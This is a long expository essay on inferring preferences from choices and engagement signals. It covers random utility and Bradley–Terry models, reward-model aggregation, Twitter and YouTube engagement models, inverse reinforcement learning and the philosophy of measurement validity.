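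Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that the usual fitting procedure may have no solution, and they add a penalty for large scores, which guarantees one. The result then depends on the penalty's weight. In their formula, the gap between the tins is about 2.1 with a weight of 0.1 and about 3.9 with a weight of 0.01.

A shopper's choices between two tins show how reliably she ranks them, but prices are a better guide to how much the difference matters to her. If she buys the cheaper tin but switches when the shop cuts the price of the dearer one by two cents, her original preference was worth less than two cents.

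Michell finds a similar oddity in *psychometrics*, the branch of psychology that builds tests and questionnaires, in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008). Many psychometric models use the errors people make to work out distances. If better testing conditions removed all error, each person would pass every question up to a certain difficulty and fail the rest, and the results would give only an order. In other sciences, more precise observation usually brings more precise measurement. Michell compares this to seeing planets around a star through a haze and losing sight of them when the haze clears, which would make us suspect that the haze had produced them.

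This argument doesn't seem to hold in general, because we can infer a distance from noisy choices if we know how large the noise is. If the shop gave each tin a random discount of up to ten cents, the shopper's choices would vary, and we could work out from the choices and discounts that her preference was worth one cent. But Michell's suspicion does apply to the ordinary use of the Bradley–Terry model, where the analyst assumes the noise rather than measuring it separately.

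### The second bus

The model extends to longer menus by giving each option a share of choices proportional to exp(score). The best-known problem with this involves a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, so the car and the red bus have equal scores. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Because the commuter doesn't care about colour, all three scores are equal, and the model predicts that each option gets a third of the trips, with driving falling from 50% to 33%. We would expect the car to keep its 50% and the buses to get 25% each.

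The model goes wrong because it treats the noise in each option's score as independent. On a day when the commuter feels like taking a bus, the scores of both buses rise. Because the model shares out choices in proportion to exp(score), it also keeps the ratio of car choices to red bus choices the same whatever other options are available, a property economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Comparing the options in pairs would not reveal the mistake, because car against red bus, car against blue bus and red bus against blue bus all split 50–50, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

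Video feeds often contain many nearly identical options. If a viewer likes dog clips and bridge films equally, and her app offers her ten nearly identical dog clips and one bridge film, the model predicts that she will choose a dog clip ten times out of eleven.

Thurstone's original law has a term for shared noise:

s_A − s_B = z × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

The σs are the sizes of the fluctuations, r is the correlation between them, and z is the share of people choosing A converted into standard deviations (about 0.67 for 75%). In the example of the tins, the two are identical, so any change in how much the shopper wants tomatoes affects both equally. That makes r equal to 1 and the two σs the same, so the square root is zero. The difference between the tins then doesn't fluctuate, and the shopper makes the same choice every time, however small the gap.

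We can't estimate a separate r for each pair because, as Thurstone pointed out, every new comparison would bring a new unknown, and there would always be more unknowns than observations. If r is the same for all pairs, five samples are just enough, because they give ten comparisons for nine unknowns. Economists often group similar options and let the noise within a group be correlated, but someone has to decide on the groups. Red and blue buses obviously belong together, while a bus and a tram might not. The choice data may help settle this, but only if they include menus where similar options appear together.

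### One score for people who disagree

The 75% in the Bradley–Terry example could also come from four people, three of whom always choose A and one of whom always chooses B. The gap would still be 1.10, but it would describe none of them, because each has a firm preference. Thurstone saw this risk and said that judgments from a group were safe to use as long as the group was not "split in some curious way".

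Chatbot developers train one reward model on comparisons made by many people. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the scores such a model gives when the data leave out something that affects people's answers, such as who they are. They proved that if every pair of options comes up equally often, the scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often, on average, they beat the others.

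Suppose five people compare three replies from a chatbot. Three rank the replies A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reply B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Reply C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but B gets the highest score because it has the highest average. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives B a lead of about 0.3 over A, which implies that B should win 58% of their contests, but it loses 60% of them. If we drop C, which is nobody's first choice, A gets the highest score.

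People who know how the scores work also have a reason to lie. If A's three supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

The scores also don't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented figures, that the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to everyone else. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but users prefer answers without the information in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores answers that include it lower by ln 4, or about 1.39.

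More comparisons would not help, because everyone would make the same choices even if the information were worth only 2 points to the students who need it. The average would then be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Averaging also assumes that we can compare one student's points with another's, which is a further problem. The two rankings agree when people's disagreements are independent from one option to the next and follow the same pattern for each. A grant that matters enormously to a few people and slightly annoys the rest breaks that condition.

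Researchers can detect some of these splits. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which some people had picked the more helpful of two replies and others had picked the less harmful one. The replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. The drop shows that the combined data mix different standards, but not which standard should take priority.

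### Are there distances to measure?

So far we have assumed that Maya likes lemon cake more than strawberry by some amount, even if we don't know what it is. Michell doubts that psychological attributes have amounts at all. A length of five metres consists of a length of three metres and a length of two, so it makes sense to ask whether two differences in length are equal. Things that can be put in order don't necessarily have this structure. Michell complains that psychologists who build tests assume it without checking, and mostly without noticing. Michell's later article *Thorndike's Credo* (2020) traces the assumption to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's maxim that whatever exists "exists in some amount and can be measured".

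Larroulet Philippi discusses Michell's example of a scale that ranks elderly people by how independent they are. People tend to lose the abilities on the scale in a fixed order. Climbing stairs is among the first to go and bowel control is the last. Someone who can do everything another person can, plus one more thing, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe alone are different kinds of loss, and Michell thinks there is no fact about which is larger. Preferences could work the same way. If Maya prefers lemon to strawberry because it is sharper, and strawberry to chocolate because it is lighter, perhaps neither difference is bigger.

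Larroulet Philippi replies that if independence is just a collection of abilities, it isn't even ordinal, because two people who lose their abilities in different orders can't be ranked. If an attribute is instead an underlying cause of what people can do, as many psychologists think, it could still be a quantity even though the abilities differ. Temperature also began as a matter of hotter and colder, and physicists took centuries to justify treating it as a quantity. But Larroulet Philippi accepts that the optimists now have to build and refine quantitative theories of the attributes they study, and that most human attributes still lack detailed theories of this kind.

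An earlier reply, *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004), argues that Michell's charge largely misses *item response models*, which predict how likely a person is to answer a given question correctly. The simplest, the Rasch model, uses Bradley and Terry's formula but replaces one score with a person's ability and the other with a question's difficulty. If such a model assumes quantities and fits the data, the data seem to support the assumption. Michell answers that test designers usually throw out questions that fit badly, and that with enough effort they could assemble a test to fit any model.

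Vessonen argues that representational theory and psychometrics are both needed here. Representational theory can prove that an interval scale exists if the data meet certain conditions, but it can't establish whether real data meet them. Psychometric tests can provide evidence on that. For the Rasch model, the conditions come from work by R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, and they concern only who does better on which question. Suppose Asha does at least as well on a medium question as Bill does on an easy one, and Bill does at least as well on a hard question as Carl does on the medium one. If ability and difficulty are distances along one line, Asha's lead over Bill is at least as large as the gap between easy and medium, and Bill's lead over Carl is at least as large as the gap between medium and hard. Asha must therefore do at least as well on the hard question as Carl does on the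 easy one. If she doesn't, ability and difficulty are not distances along one line, or at least not in this form.

Vessonen accepts that a good fit doesn't prove that an attribute is a quantity, since a test of fit checks several assumptions at once. That seems right, and Michell's doubt still applies to any attribute that nobody has tested in this way. But such tests let us investigate the doubt. For pairwise choices, we can check whether the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. We can't check this with a café's average star rating, because the number of stars each customer gave doesn't show whether the steps between stars are equal.

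## Inferring one hidden state from many kinds of act

Someone who finishes a video may also click "like", share it or write a comment. Each act is weak evidence that she enjoyed the video, but together they should be stronger evidence than any one alone. A *latent-variable model* combines them. It assumes that a hidden state makes each act more or less likely, and infers the state from the acts. The random utility model is a simple case in which the only acts are choices.

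Suppose a viewer enjoys half of the videos she sees. She finishes 80% of the ones she enjoys and 40% of the others, and she presses like on 10% of the ones she enjoys and 1% of the others. Before she does anything, the odds that she enjoys a video are 1 to 1. If she finishes it, the odds double to 2 to 1. If she also presses like, they rise tenfold to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

The last step assumes that finishing and liking are independent once we know whether she enjoyed the video. Suppose instead that the like button appears only at the end. Then anyone who likes a video has already finished it, so finishing adds no evidence, and the odds are only 10 to 1. An analyst therefore has to decide which acts depend on which, and also needs percentages that can't be obtained from the log, as with the dog clip.

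### An anchor on Twitter

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to get around this with one act whose meaning they thought they knew. They studied the notifications that Twitter sent to recommend tweets, and assumed that a user either valued a notification or did not. Users could click a notification in the app or open it from their phone's home screen, and then reply, retweet, mark the tweet as a favourite or linger on it. They could also click "See less often", which the researchers assumed nobody does for a notification they value. They called this act the *anchor*, because they inferred what the other acts meant from how those acts related to it.

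Here is how it works, with invented figures. Suppose users flag 0.5% of the tweets they click. Suppose also that they flag 2% of the clicked tweets they don't value, and none of the ones they do. Then

share of clicked tweets they don't value × 2% = 0.5%,

so the share is 25%. If users flag only 0.1% of the tweets they both click and retweet, the same calculation gives 5%. A retweet is therefore stronger evidence of value than a click, and nobody had to choose a weight for it.

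But suppose that users flag 1% of the clicked tweets they don't value instead of 2%. The two shares double to 50% and 10%, although nothing in the log has changed. This would matter if Twitter wanted to know how many of the clicked notifications had been worth sending, but not much if it only wanted to rank acts, because a retweet would still count for more than a click.

The method rests on three assumptions about flagging:

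1. Users flag valued and unvalued tweets at different rates, whatever else they do with them. If the rates were equal, flags would reveal nothing about value.
2. Flagging does not affect the other acts. This is plausible if people usually flag a tweet last. Together with the model's map of which acts affect which, it lets us use the same 2% for tweets that users retweet.
3. A flag is equally strong evidence about value whether or not the user clicked or opened the notification first.

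Under these assumptions, Milli and colleagues prove that four inputs determine a single probability that a user values a notification, for every combination of acts. This is an *identification* result, meaning that the data and assumptions allow only one answer. The first input is the log of acts. The second is the overall share of notifications that users value, set at 50%. The third is the chance that users value a notification they have flagged, set at zero. The fourth is how often users see, click and open notifications they value, and how often they see, click and open those they don't.

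They estimated the fourth input by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users clicked 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the chosen ones. The click rate is then 10% for unvalued notifications and must be 30% for valued ones, because the two rates average 20%. Three-quarters of the clicks on chosen notifications therefore went to valued ones and a quarter to unvalued ones. If users flagged 0.5% of everything they clicked, they must have flagged 2% of that quarter, which is the figure we started with.

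If users had valued a tenth of the random notifications, the unvalued share of clicks would be about 19% instead of 25%. Milli and colleagues call this step a rough heuristic. They also warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more clicks without sending anything more valuable.

Their first version of the model treated all acts as independent once value was known. It produced mostly negative probabilities, including −119% for a click. The second version allowed for strict prerequisites, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. The third also allowed clicking and opening to affect flagging:

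| What the user did | Probability of value, second version | Probability of value, third version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 32% | 65% |
| Opened from the home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Marked as favourite | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted | 72% | 96% |

In the second version, a click lowered the estimated probability that the user valued a tweet from its starting point of 50%. Users could flag a notification without clicking it, but they often clicked first, probably to see what it was. Clicked tweets therefore got more flags, which led the model to wrongly treat a click as a sign that the user did not value the tweet.

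The third version produced the pattern the researchers expected, in which every act except opting out of notifications is evidence of value. But they had revised the model because an earlier version did not show this pattern, so the result is only weak evidence that the model is right. The 93% figure for replies is also suspicious, because people on the platform often reply in anger. If users argue with tweets they dislike instead of flagging them, those tweets will have few flags, and the model will treat them as valued.

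Other designers set the weights by hand. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI assistants built from more than a million records of social media use. About 5% of the signals in the underlying data were explicit, such as likes and comments, and the rest were implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. An explicit act that supports a preference counts for 1 point and an implicit one for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points to enter a user's profile if the evidence is explicit, and 50 if it is implicit.

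The system ignores a single skip, because the user may have been busy, but it can count many similar skips in a short time as dislike. Repeated skips are better evidence of dislike than a single skip if the other possible causes vary from one skip to the next. They add much less evidence if the same cause recurs, such as when a user skips cooking videos every morning because she is changing trains.

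### Separating enjoyment from length and habit

The YouTube Shorts model of Chang and colleagues has no single anchor. It tries to remove the influences that make acts hard to interpret, and then explains what remains with three hidden factors. For each act, such as finishing a video or liking it, the model adds two parts:

log-odds of the act = baseline + advantage.

The baseline depends only on the video's length, the user's habits and the current session. The advantage comes from the hidden factors. Before the video plays, the model estimates these factors from YouTube's data about the viewer and the video. During training, YouTube adjusts the estimates until they help predict what viewers do.

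Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline chance of finishing is 80% for the fifteen-second dog clip and 20% for the three-minute bridge film, or odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. For the woman on the train, the model predicts 80% for the dog clip and 50% for the bridge film. The dog clip has no advantage, because her chance of finishing it matches the baseline. Her odds of finishing the bridge film are four times the baseline odds, so its advantage is ln 4, or about 1.39. This measure favours the bridge film, even though she is more likely to finish the dog clip.

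YouTube trains the baseline separately, so the hidden factors explain only what the baseline doesn't. This reduces the distortion Ines and Tom ran into, but it can also remove real preferences. If people enjoy short videos more than long ones, the baseline will account for that difference too. Chang and colleagues report that their consumption score stays roughly flat as videos get longer, which is good only if enjoyment doesn't depend much on length.

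The three hidden factors are *consumption*, which explains acts like watching and finishing; *active response*, the tendency to react at all; and *valence*, whether the reaction is positive or negative. Suppose three people watch a video to the end, then one scrolls on, one likes it and one dislikes it. Consumption is the same for all three. The person who scrolls on differs from the other two in active response, and those two differ from each other in valence.

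The ranking score uses consumption and valence but leaves out active response. A viewer who is likely to react to a video may praise it or complain about it, so a high chance of a reaction is not evidence that she will enjoy it. Active response is still useful in training because it accounts for why some views produce likes, dislikes and comments while others produce none.

The data don't label the factors, and without restrictions the model could mix them in any proportion and predict just as well. Chang and colleagues therefore restricted which factors could explain which acts, and used dislikes and satisfaction surveys to set which end of the valence scale is positive. They trained the model from scratch three times, and each time liked videos and videos with negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on valence. This suggests that the factor is stable, though the restrictions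 were designed to produce a factor of this kind.

They then compared the model's predictions with those of the one already in use:

| Prediction | Old model | New model | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time (typical error) | 24.47 | 23.35 | lower |
| Finishing the video | 0.6898 | 0.6722 | higher |
| Liking | 0.2522 | 0.3190 | higher |
| Disliking | 0.0038 | 0.0054 | higher |

The scores in the last three rows measure how well each model picks out the views that led to the act, with 1 as a perfect score. The clearest gain is for likes. The baseline alone scores 0.1860 and the hidden factors alone score only 0.0715, so a viewer's habits and circumstances help a lot in predicting whether she will press the like button.

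The new model is worse than the old one at predicting who will finish a video. Chang and colleagues explain that the old model benefited from people finishing short videos more often. The new model does better on videos longer than a minute and worse on shorter ones, and they take this as a sign that it captures "genuine user preference". That is possible, but a model that was simply worse on short videos would give the same result.

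In a 14-day online test, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, without a notable change in the other measures the company monitors for side effects. The test compared the two models on live traffic over the same period, so the rise is good evidence that the new ranking changed whatever the metric records. But Chang and colleagues don't define the metric. If it counts likes or survey answers, the test shows that the model got more of the kinds of signals it was trained on. To conclude that people enjoyed themselves more, we would need separate evidence that the metric tracks enjoyment.

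### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Both models explain each video or tweet separately, but people often do something now for the sake of something later. A reader may slog through a dull chapter to reach the end of a story. If we looked at that chapter alone, we would overestimate how much she liked it.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes this into account. It searches for a *reward function* that would make an observed sequence of acts a good plan. A reward function is a rule that gives points to each act in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a version that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like distance, traffic and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended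 routes by 16% to 24%.

Ng and Russell also saw that a reward of zero for every act in every situation fits any behaviour, because all plans then tie for best. They therefore looked for rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also added a penalty that favours giving points in only a few situations. These are sensible rules of thumb, but the behaviour does not show that they pick the right reward.

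Later methods assume that people choose with random noise, as in a random utility model. This rules out a reward of zero for everything, because someone with nothing to gain would choose more or less at random. But many other rewards still fit the same behaviour. Suppose a commuter walks to the office through a café. We could add 5 points to her reward for entering the café and subtract 5 for leaving it. If she always ends up at the office, the points cancel out and she will take the same route (ignoring any discount for later points). We therefore can't tell from her route whether she loves arriving at the café and hates leaving, or feels nothing about either.

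*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states this limit in general form, explaining that adjustments of this kind remain possible however much behaviour we observe. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from problems with finitely many situations and acts to much more general ones.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If the commuter's employer let her work from the café, the version of her who loves arriving and hates leaving might stay there all day. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers can resolve this ambiguity, up to a constant, if they observe the same person in two environments that differ enough in where her acts lead.

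Another solution is to fix the reward of one act in advance, much as the Twitter researchers fixed the meaning of "See less often". A study of serialised fiction, for example, assumes that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind produces wrong estimates of the other rewards, even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. If the reader stops on some nights because she needs to sleep, stopping is worth more on those nights, and the model may underestimate the reward of the chapters instead.

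### Goals or mistakes?

These results all assume that people plan well, apart from some noise. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial may have wanted less pain but misremembered which trial hurt more. Or they may have cared about how the trial ended and made the right choice for that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents her goals, and a *planner*, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all her biases. We observe only the behaviour. For any goals we like to name, some planner would turn them into exactly that behaviour, so without assumptions about the planner we can't rule out any goals. Three explanations always fit:

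| Her goals | Her planning |
|---|---|
| None | She follows a fixed script, whatever her goals |
| To do exactly what she does | She always picks the act with the most points |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always picks the act with the fewest points |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude these absurd explanations by using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that the absurd explanations are among the simplest.

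Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do in every situation has a million lines. A program that describes her goals and her planner also reproduces her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a million lines. Each absurd explanation needs only a few lines more than a million. For example, to describe her goal as "to do exactly what she does", we take the program for her behaviour and add a rule that awards a point whenever she follows it.

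A sensible explanation needs more detail, because it must separate a person's goals from her mistakes. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is for each person, and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a person's behaviour does not settle such questions, so the answers have to be added to the program, which makes it longer.

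They call this last step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. What counts as simple also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. But another part of their argument does not depend on the conjecture. If we take any sensible explanation, reverse all its goals, and make the planner reverse them again before acting, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a couple of minus signs. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the students wanted less pain or more.

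A machine may try to serve a person's goals after inferring them from behaviour. If it assumes nothing about how the person turns goals into actions, then whatever it does, some goals that fit the behaviour would make its actions at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Adding assumptions

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two possible worlds that would produce the same records but in which the right action is different. Any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. More records of the same kind won't help, but reliable statements from the person, deliberate interventions and justified assumptions can.

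Armstrong and Mindermann favour using *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals or planning that observation can't supply. People use them all the time. For example, we are confident that the students did not want pain for its own sake, although their choices don't prove it. People often agree about what others want and when others make mistakes, so they must share many of these assumptions. But in a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

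With strong enough assumptions, we can recover a person's preferences exactly. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that people sometimes choose deliberately and otherwise choose automatically. Deliberate choices always go to the best option on the menu. Automatic choices are random, and each option has a fixed weight that reflects, for example, how eye-catching it is. Here are invented figures for Nina, who eats at the same cafeteria every day:

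| On the counter | Takes fruit | Takes yoghurt | Takes cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, yoghurt and cake | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Yoghurt and cake | – | 60% | 40% |
| Fruit and cake | 60% | – | 40% |
| Fruit and yoghurt | 70% | 30% | – |

When all three are available, Nina takes cake twice as often as yoghurt. When the fruit runs out, she takes yoghurt 60% of the time and cake 40%. In the model, fruit is her deliberate favourite, so when it is available, all her choices of cake and yoghurt are automatic, and they favour cake by two to one. Without fruit, her automatic choices still split two to one, but her deliberate choices all go to yoghurt. The 40% that goes to cake must therefore be two-thirds of her automatic choices, which means that 60% of all her choices are automatic and 40% are deliberate. Her deliberate ranking is fruit, yoghurt, cake, and the other two menus rule out every alternative.

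Masatlioglu and Vu prove that, if the model is true, menus of two and three options are always enough to recover the ranking, the weights and the share of deliberate choices. But they also point out that the same formula describes someone who sometimes follows a recommended ranking. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the recovered ranking is the person's own. If Nina follows her doctor's advice on 40% of days, "fruit, yoghurt, cake" is the doctor's ranking, and she may really want the cake.

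Language models may be able to supply some of our shared assumptions about motives, since they learn from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) uses these models to infer motives from records of what people do on their computers. A student who asks a chatbot to do her homework may not care about the subject, or she may want to learn but have taken on too much. The system looks for other acts that could favour one explanation, such as asking how to get into research.

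In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, the system's conclusions scored 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method, and 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72. So the system explained more, but its conclusions were probably a little less reliable. It is also harder to check why a student uses a chatbot than whether she uses one.

### Changing the situation

If assumptions seem arbitrary, we could watch people in more situations. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and he has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be in love with him, take his confidence as a sign that he holds them, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

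We could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds whenever he has the weaker hand, it looks more likely that she loves him. But this inference assumes that she then plans sensibly. An observer who allowed for any kind of planner could still say that she wants the money and reliably does the wrong thing. So observing more situations helps with the café example but not with Armstrong and Mindermann's general problem, which assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

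*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who learn by trial and error but misperceive some of the results. Suppose a diner remembers every good meal correctly, but also remembers a third of the bad ones as good. A restaurant where 40% of meals are good will seem good to her 60% of the time, and one where 70% are good will seem good 80% of the time. She will choose exactly like an unbiased diner whose two restaurants really are good 60% and 80% of the time, so an app that records only where people eat can never tell the two diners apart.

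The app could tell them apart if it also knew how good the meals were, but that is often what it is trying to learn. Intervening can help with some biases. Suppose the app could arrange a run of bad meals at the diner's favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner would learn from them and go elsewhere, but a diner with *confirmation bias*, who dismisses evidence against what she already believes, would keep coming back. Biechy and colleagues prove that if she starts out confident enough, the app can distinguish the two as reliably as we like by making the run of bad meals long enough.

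The same test can fail when the bias stays the same whatever the diner believes. Someone who notices every bad meal but forgets some of the good ones will react to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased diner would. Researchers do not yet know whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Even where the test works, a company would need a good reason to give its customers bad meals on purpose.

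### Asking, and looking inside

Researchers can combine people's behaviour with what they say they would do. Suppose a city wants to know how many more people would cycle if it built bike lanes. Comparing neighbourhoods with and without lanes could mislead, because keen cyclists may already have moved near the existing lanes. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) suggests asking people how likely they would be to cycle with and without a lane. Researchers can then compare the real choices of people who gave the same answers but differ in whether they live near a lane.

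The answers can be inaccurate, for example because people exaggerate how much they would cycle, as long as the answers still reflect whatever makes some people keener than others. In the basic version, the answers and the real choices must also come from the same people. The city can use this method to estimate how many people would use a new lane, but not to judge whether someone who still drives is making a mistake.

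Questions can also draw attention to something a person has overlooked. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a desk might pass it over a laptop without thinking. If the robot inferred that she did not mind the risk, it would learn the wrong goal. In the proposed method, the robot asks for a second demonstration focused on the neglected feature. The method assumes that her goals were the same both times and only her attention changed. This would be wrong if she didn't care about the laptop and kept the cup away from it only because the robot had asked.

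Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. We could then tell whether she wanted the money or Bob. But we would have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and a human brain has no such labels.

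## Testing whether a measure is valid

We can't directly observe whether the woman on the train enjoyed the dog clip. To check whether finishing a video is good evidence of liking it, we would want to compare the videos she finished with the ones she liked. But to know which ones she liked, we would need another measure of liking, which we would also have to check. Without some further assumption, we seem to need a measure of liking before we can test one. A study of Twitter's notifications avoids this problem by assuming that nobody clicks "See less often" on a notification they value.

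### How thermometers got out of the circle

Physicists once had the same problem with temperature. Suppose we fill three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, mark 0 and 100 on each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divide the space between the marks evenly. When the mercury stands at 50, the alcohol stands at 44 and the water at 26. At most one of these liquids expands evenly as it warms, but we would need to know the temperature already to find out which, if any.

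*Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes several responses to this circularity. The physicist Percy Bridgman defined a quantity by the procedure that measures it, so that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light pulses are strictly two different quantities. Defining liking as watch time would likewise remove the circularity, but then watch time could never mismeasure liking, and a survey would have to be measuring something else. Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly until scientists agreed on a standard.

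The philosopher Hasok Chang has shown that scientists had better reasons for their choice of thermometer than Mach allowed. In the nineteenth century, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong, even if we don't know the true temperature. Air thermometers gave more consistent readings than rival types, so physicists adopted them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this was never a final proof, because someone could always vary another feature of the instruments.

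Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*. People first judged heat by touch. They trusted early thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with touch, and then used thermometers to correct touch. If lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in ice, we now treat the feeling as mistaken. Better instruments let people test theories about heat more exactly, and the results helped them build better instruments.

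We could try something similar with liking by starting with what viewers say, finding out which acts usually go with it, and then using those acts to spot careless answers. This is harder than comparing several thermometers in one bath, as Regnault did, because a viewer can't see a clip for the first time twice, and asking her about it may change what she thinks of it.

Physicists made "temperature" precise without losing much that people cared about. Bradburn and colleagues argue that some everyday concepts lose part of their meaning when anyone defines them precisely, and liking is probably one of them. A survey and watch time may then disagree because they measure different parts of liking, and refining them won't make them agree. Tal doubts that questionnaires about well-being can be developed the way thermometers were, partly because what they should measure depends on ethical considerations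 as well.

### What psychologists check

Psychologists usually collect several kinds of evidence about a measure, none of which is decisive.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the state has not changed. If Maya scores lemon cake 9 out of 10 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, though her tastes have not changed, her scores are unreliable. A reliable measure can still be invalid. If we scored cakes by the number of letters in their names, lemon cake would get the same score every day, but the score would not measure how much Maya likes it.

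*Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same state agree. Viewers who say they liked a clip should be more likely to send it to a friend than viewers who say they didn't.

*Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not simply track something else. Ines's score does badly here because it favours long videos.

A measure has *predictive validity* if it forecasts something the state should affect. For example, Maya's cake scores should help us predict what she will order next week.

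*Measurement invariance* means that people in the same state get the same scores on average, whatever group they belong to. Suppose diners in one city give five stars to any meal that had nothing wrong with it, while diners in another save five stars for the best meal of the year. Then we can't use average ratings to compare how much diners in the two cities enjoy eating out.

Unreliability makes the correlations harder to interpret. In the standard model of random error,

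observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure).

If two surveys measure exactly the same state and each has a reliability of 0.6, their answers will correlate at only 0.6. A moderate correlation can therefore come from either two reliable measures of different states or two noisy measures of the same state.

### Expected relations or a cause?

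In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what designers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea of *construct validity* from that work. They used the term *nomological network* for the web of relations that a theory predicts between constructs, and argued that a test gains support if its scores show the same pattern. Suppose the theory predicts that intelligent people know more and commit fewer crimes. If scores on an intelligence test correlate at 0.5 with general knowledge and at −0.4 with months spent in prison, the scores fit the predicted pattern.

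Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, objects that psychological theories are too loose for this, because many different states will fit the same few relations. For example, we might expect people to finish videos they like, share them, and rarely report them. But people may also do this with videos from familiar creators, so a measure that fits the pattern could be a measure of familiarity.

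*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity more simply. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. The paper distinguishes *validity*, a property of the test, from *validation*, the work of finding out whether the test has that property. Correlations can be useful in validation, but they don't make a test valid. For example, children's shoe size correlates with their reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size isn't a valid measure of reading ability.

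The causal definition seems right about shoe size but does not help much with choosing between measures. Liking a video presumably makes people watch more of it, so Ines's score and Tom's both count as valid measures of liking, although they rank the dog clip and the bridge film in opposite orders. Anyone running a feed mostly needs to know how well each score measures liking, but Borsboom accepts that validity on this definition does not come in degrees and leaves the question of how well a test measures to other parts of psychometrics. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) also questions whether a measure can be valid unconditionally.

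The other half of the definition, that the state must exist, matters more for preferences. If Joe in the cafeteria has no preference between cake and fruit until he sees the counter, a measure of his preference before then can't be valid, because there is no preference to measure.
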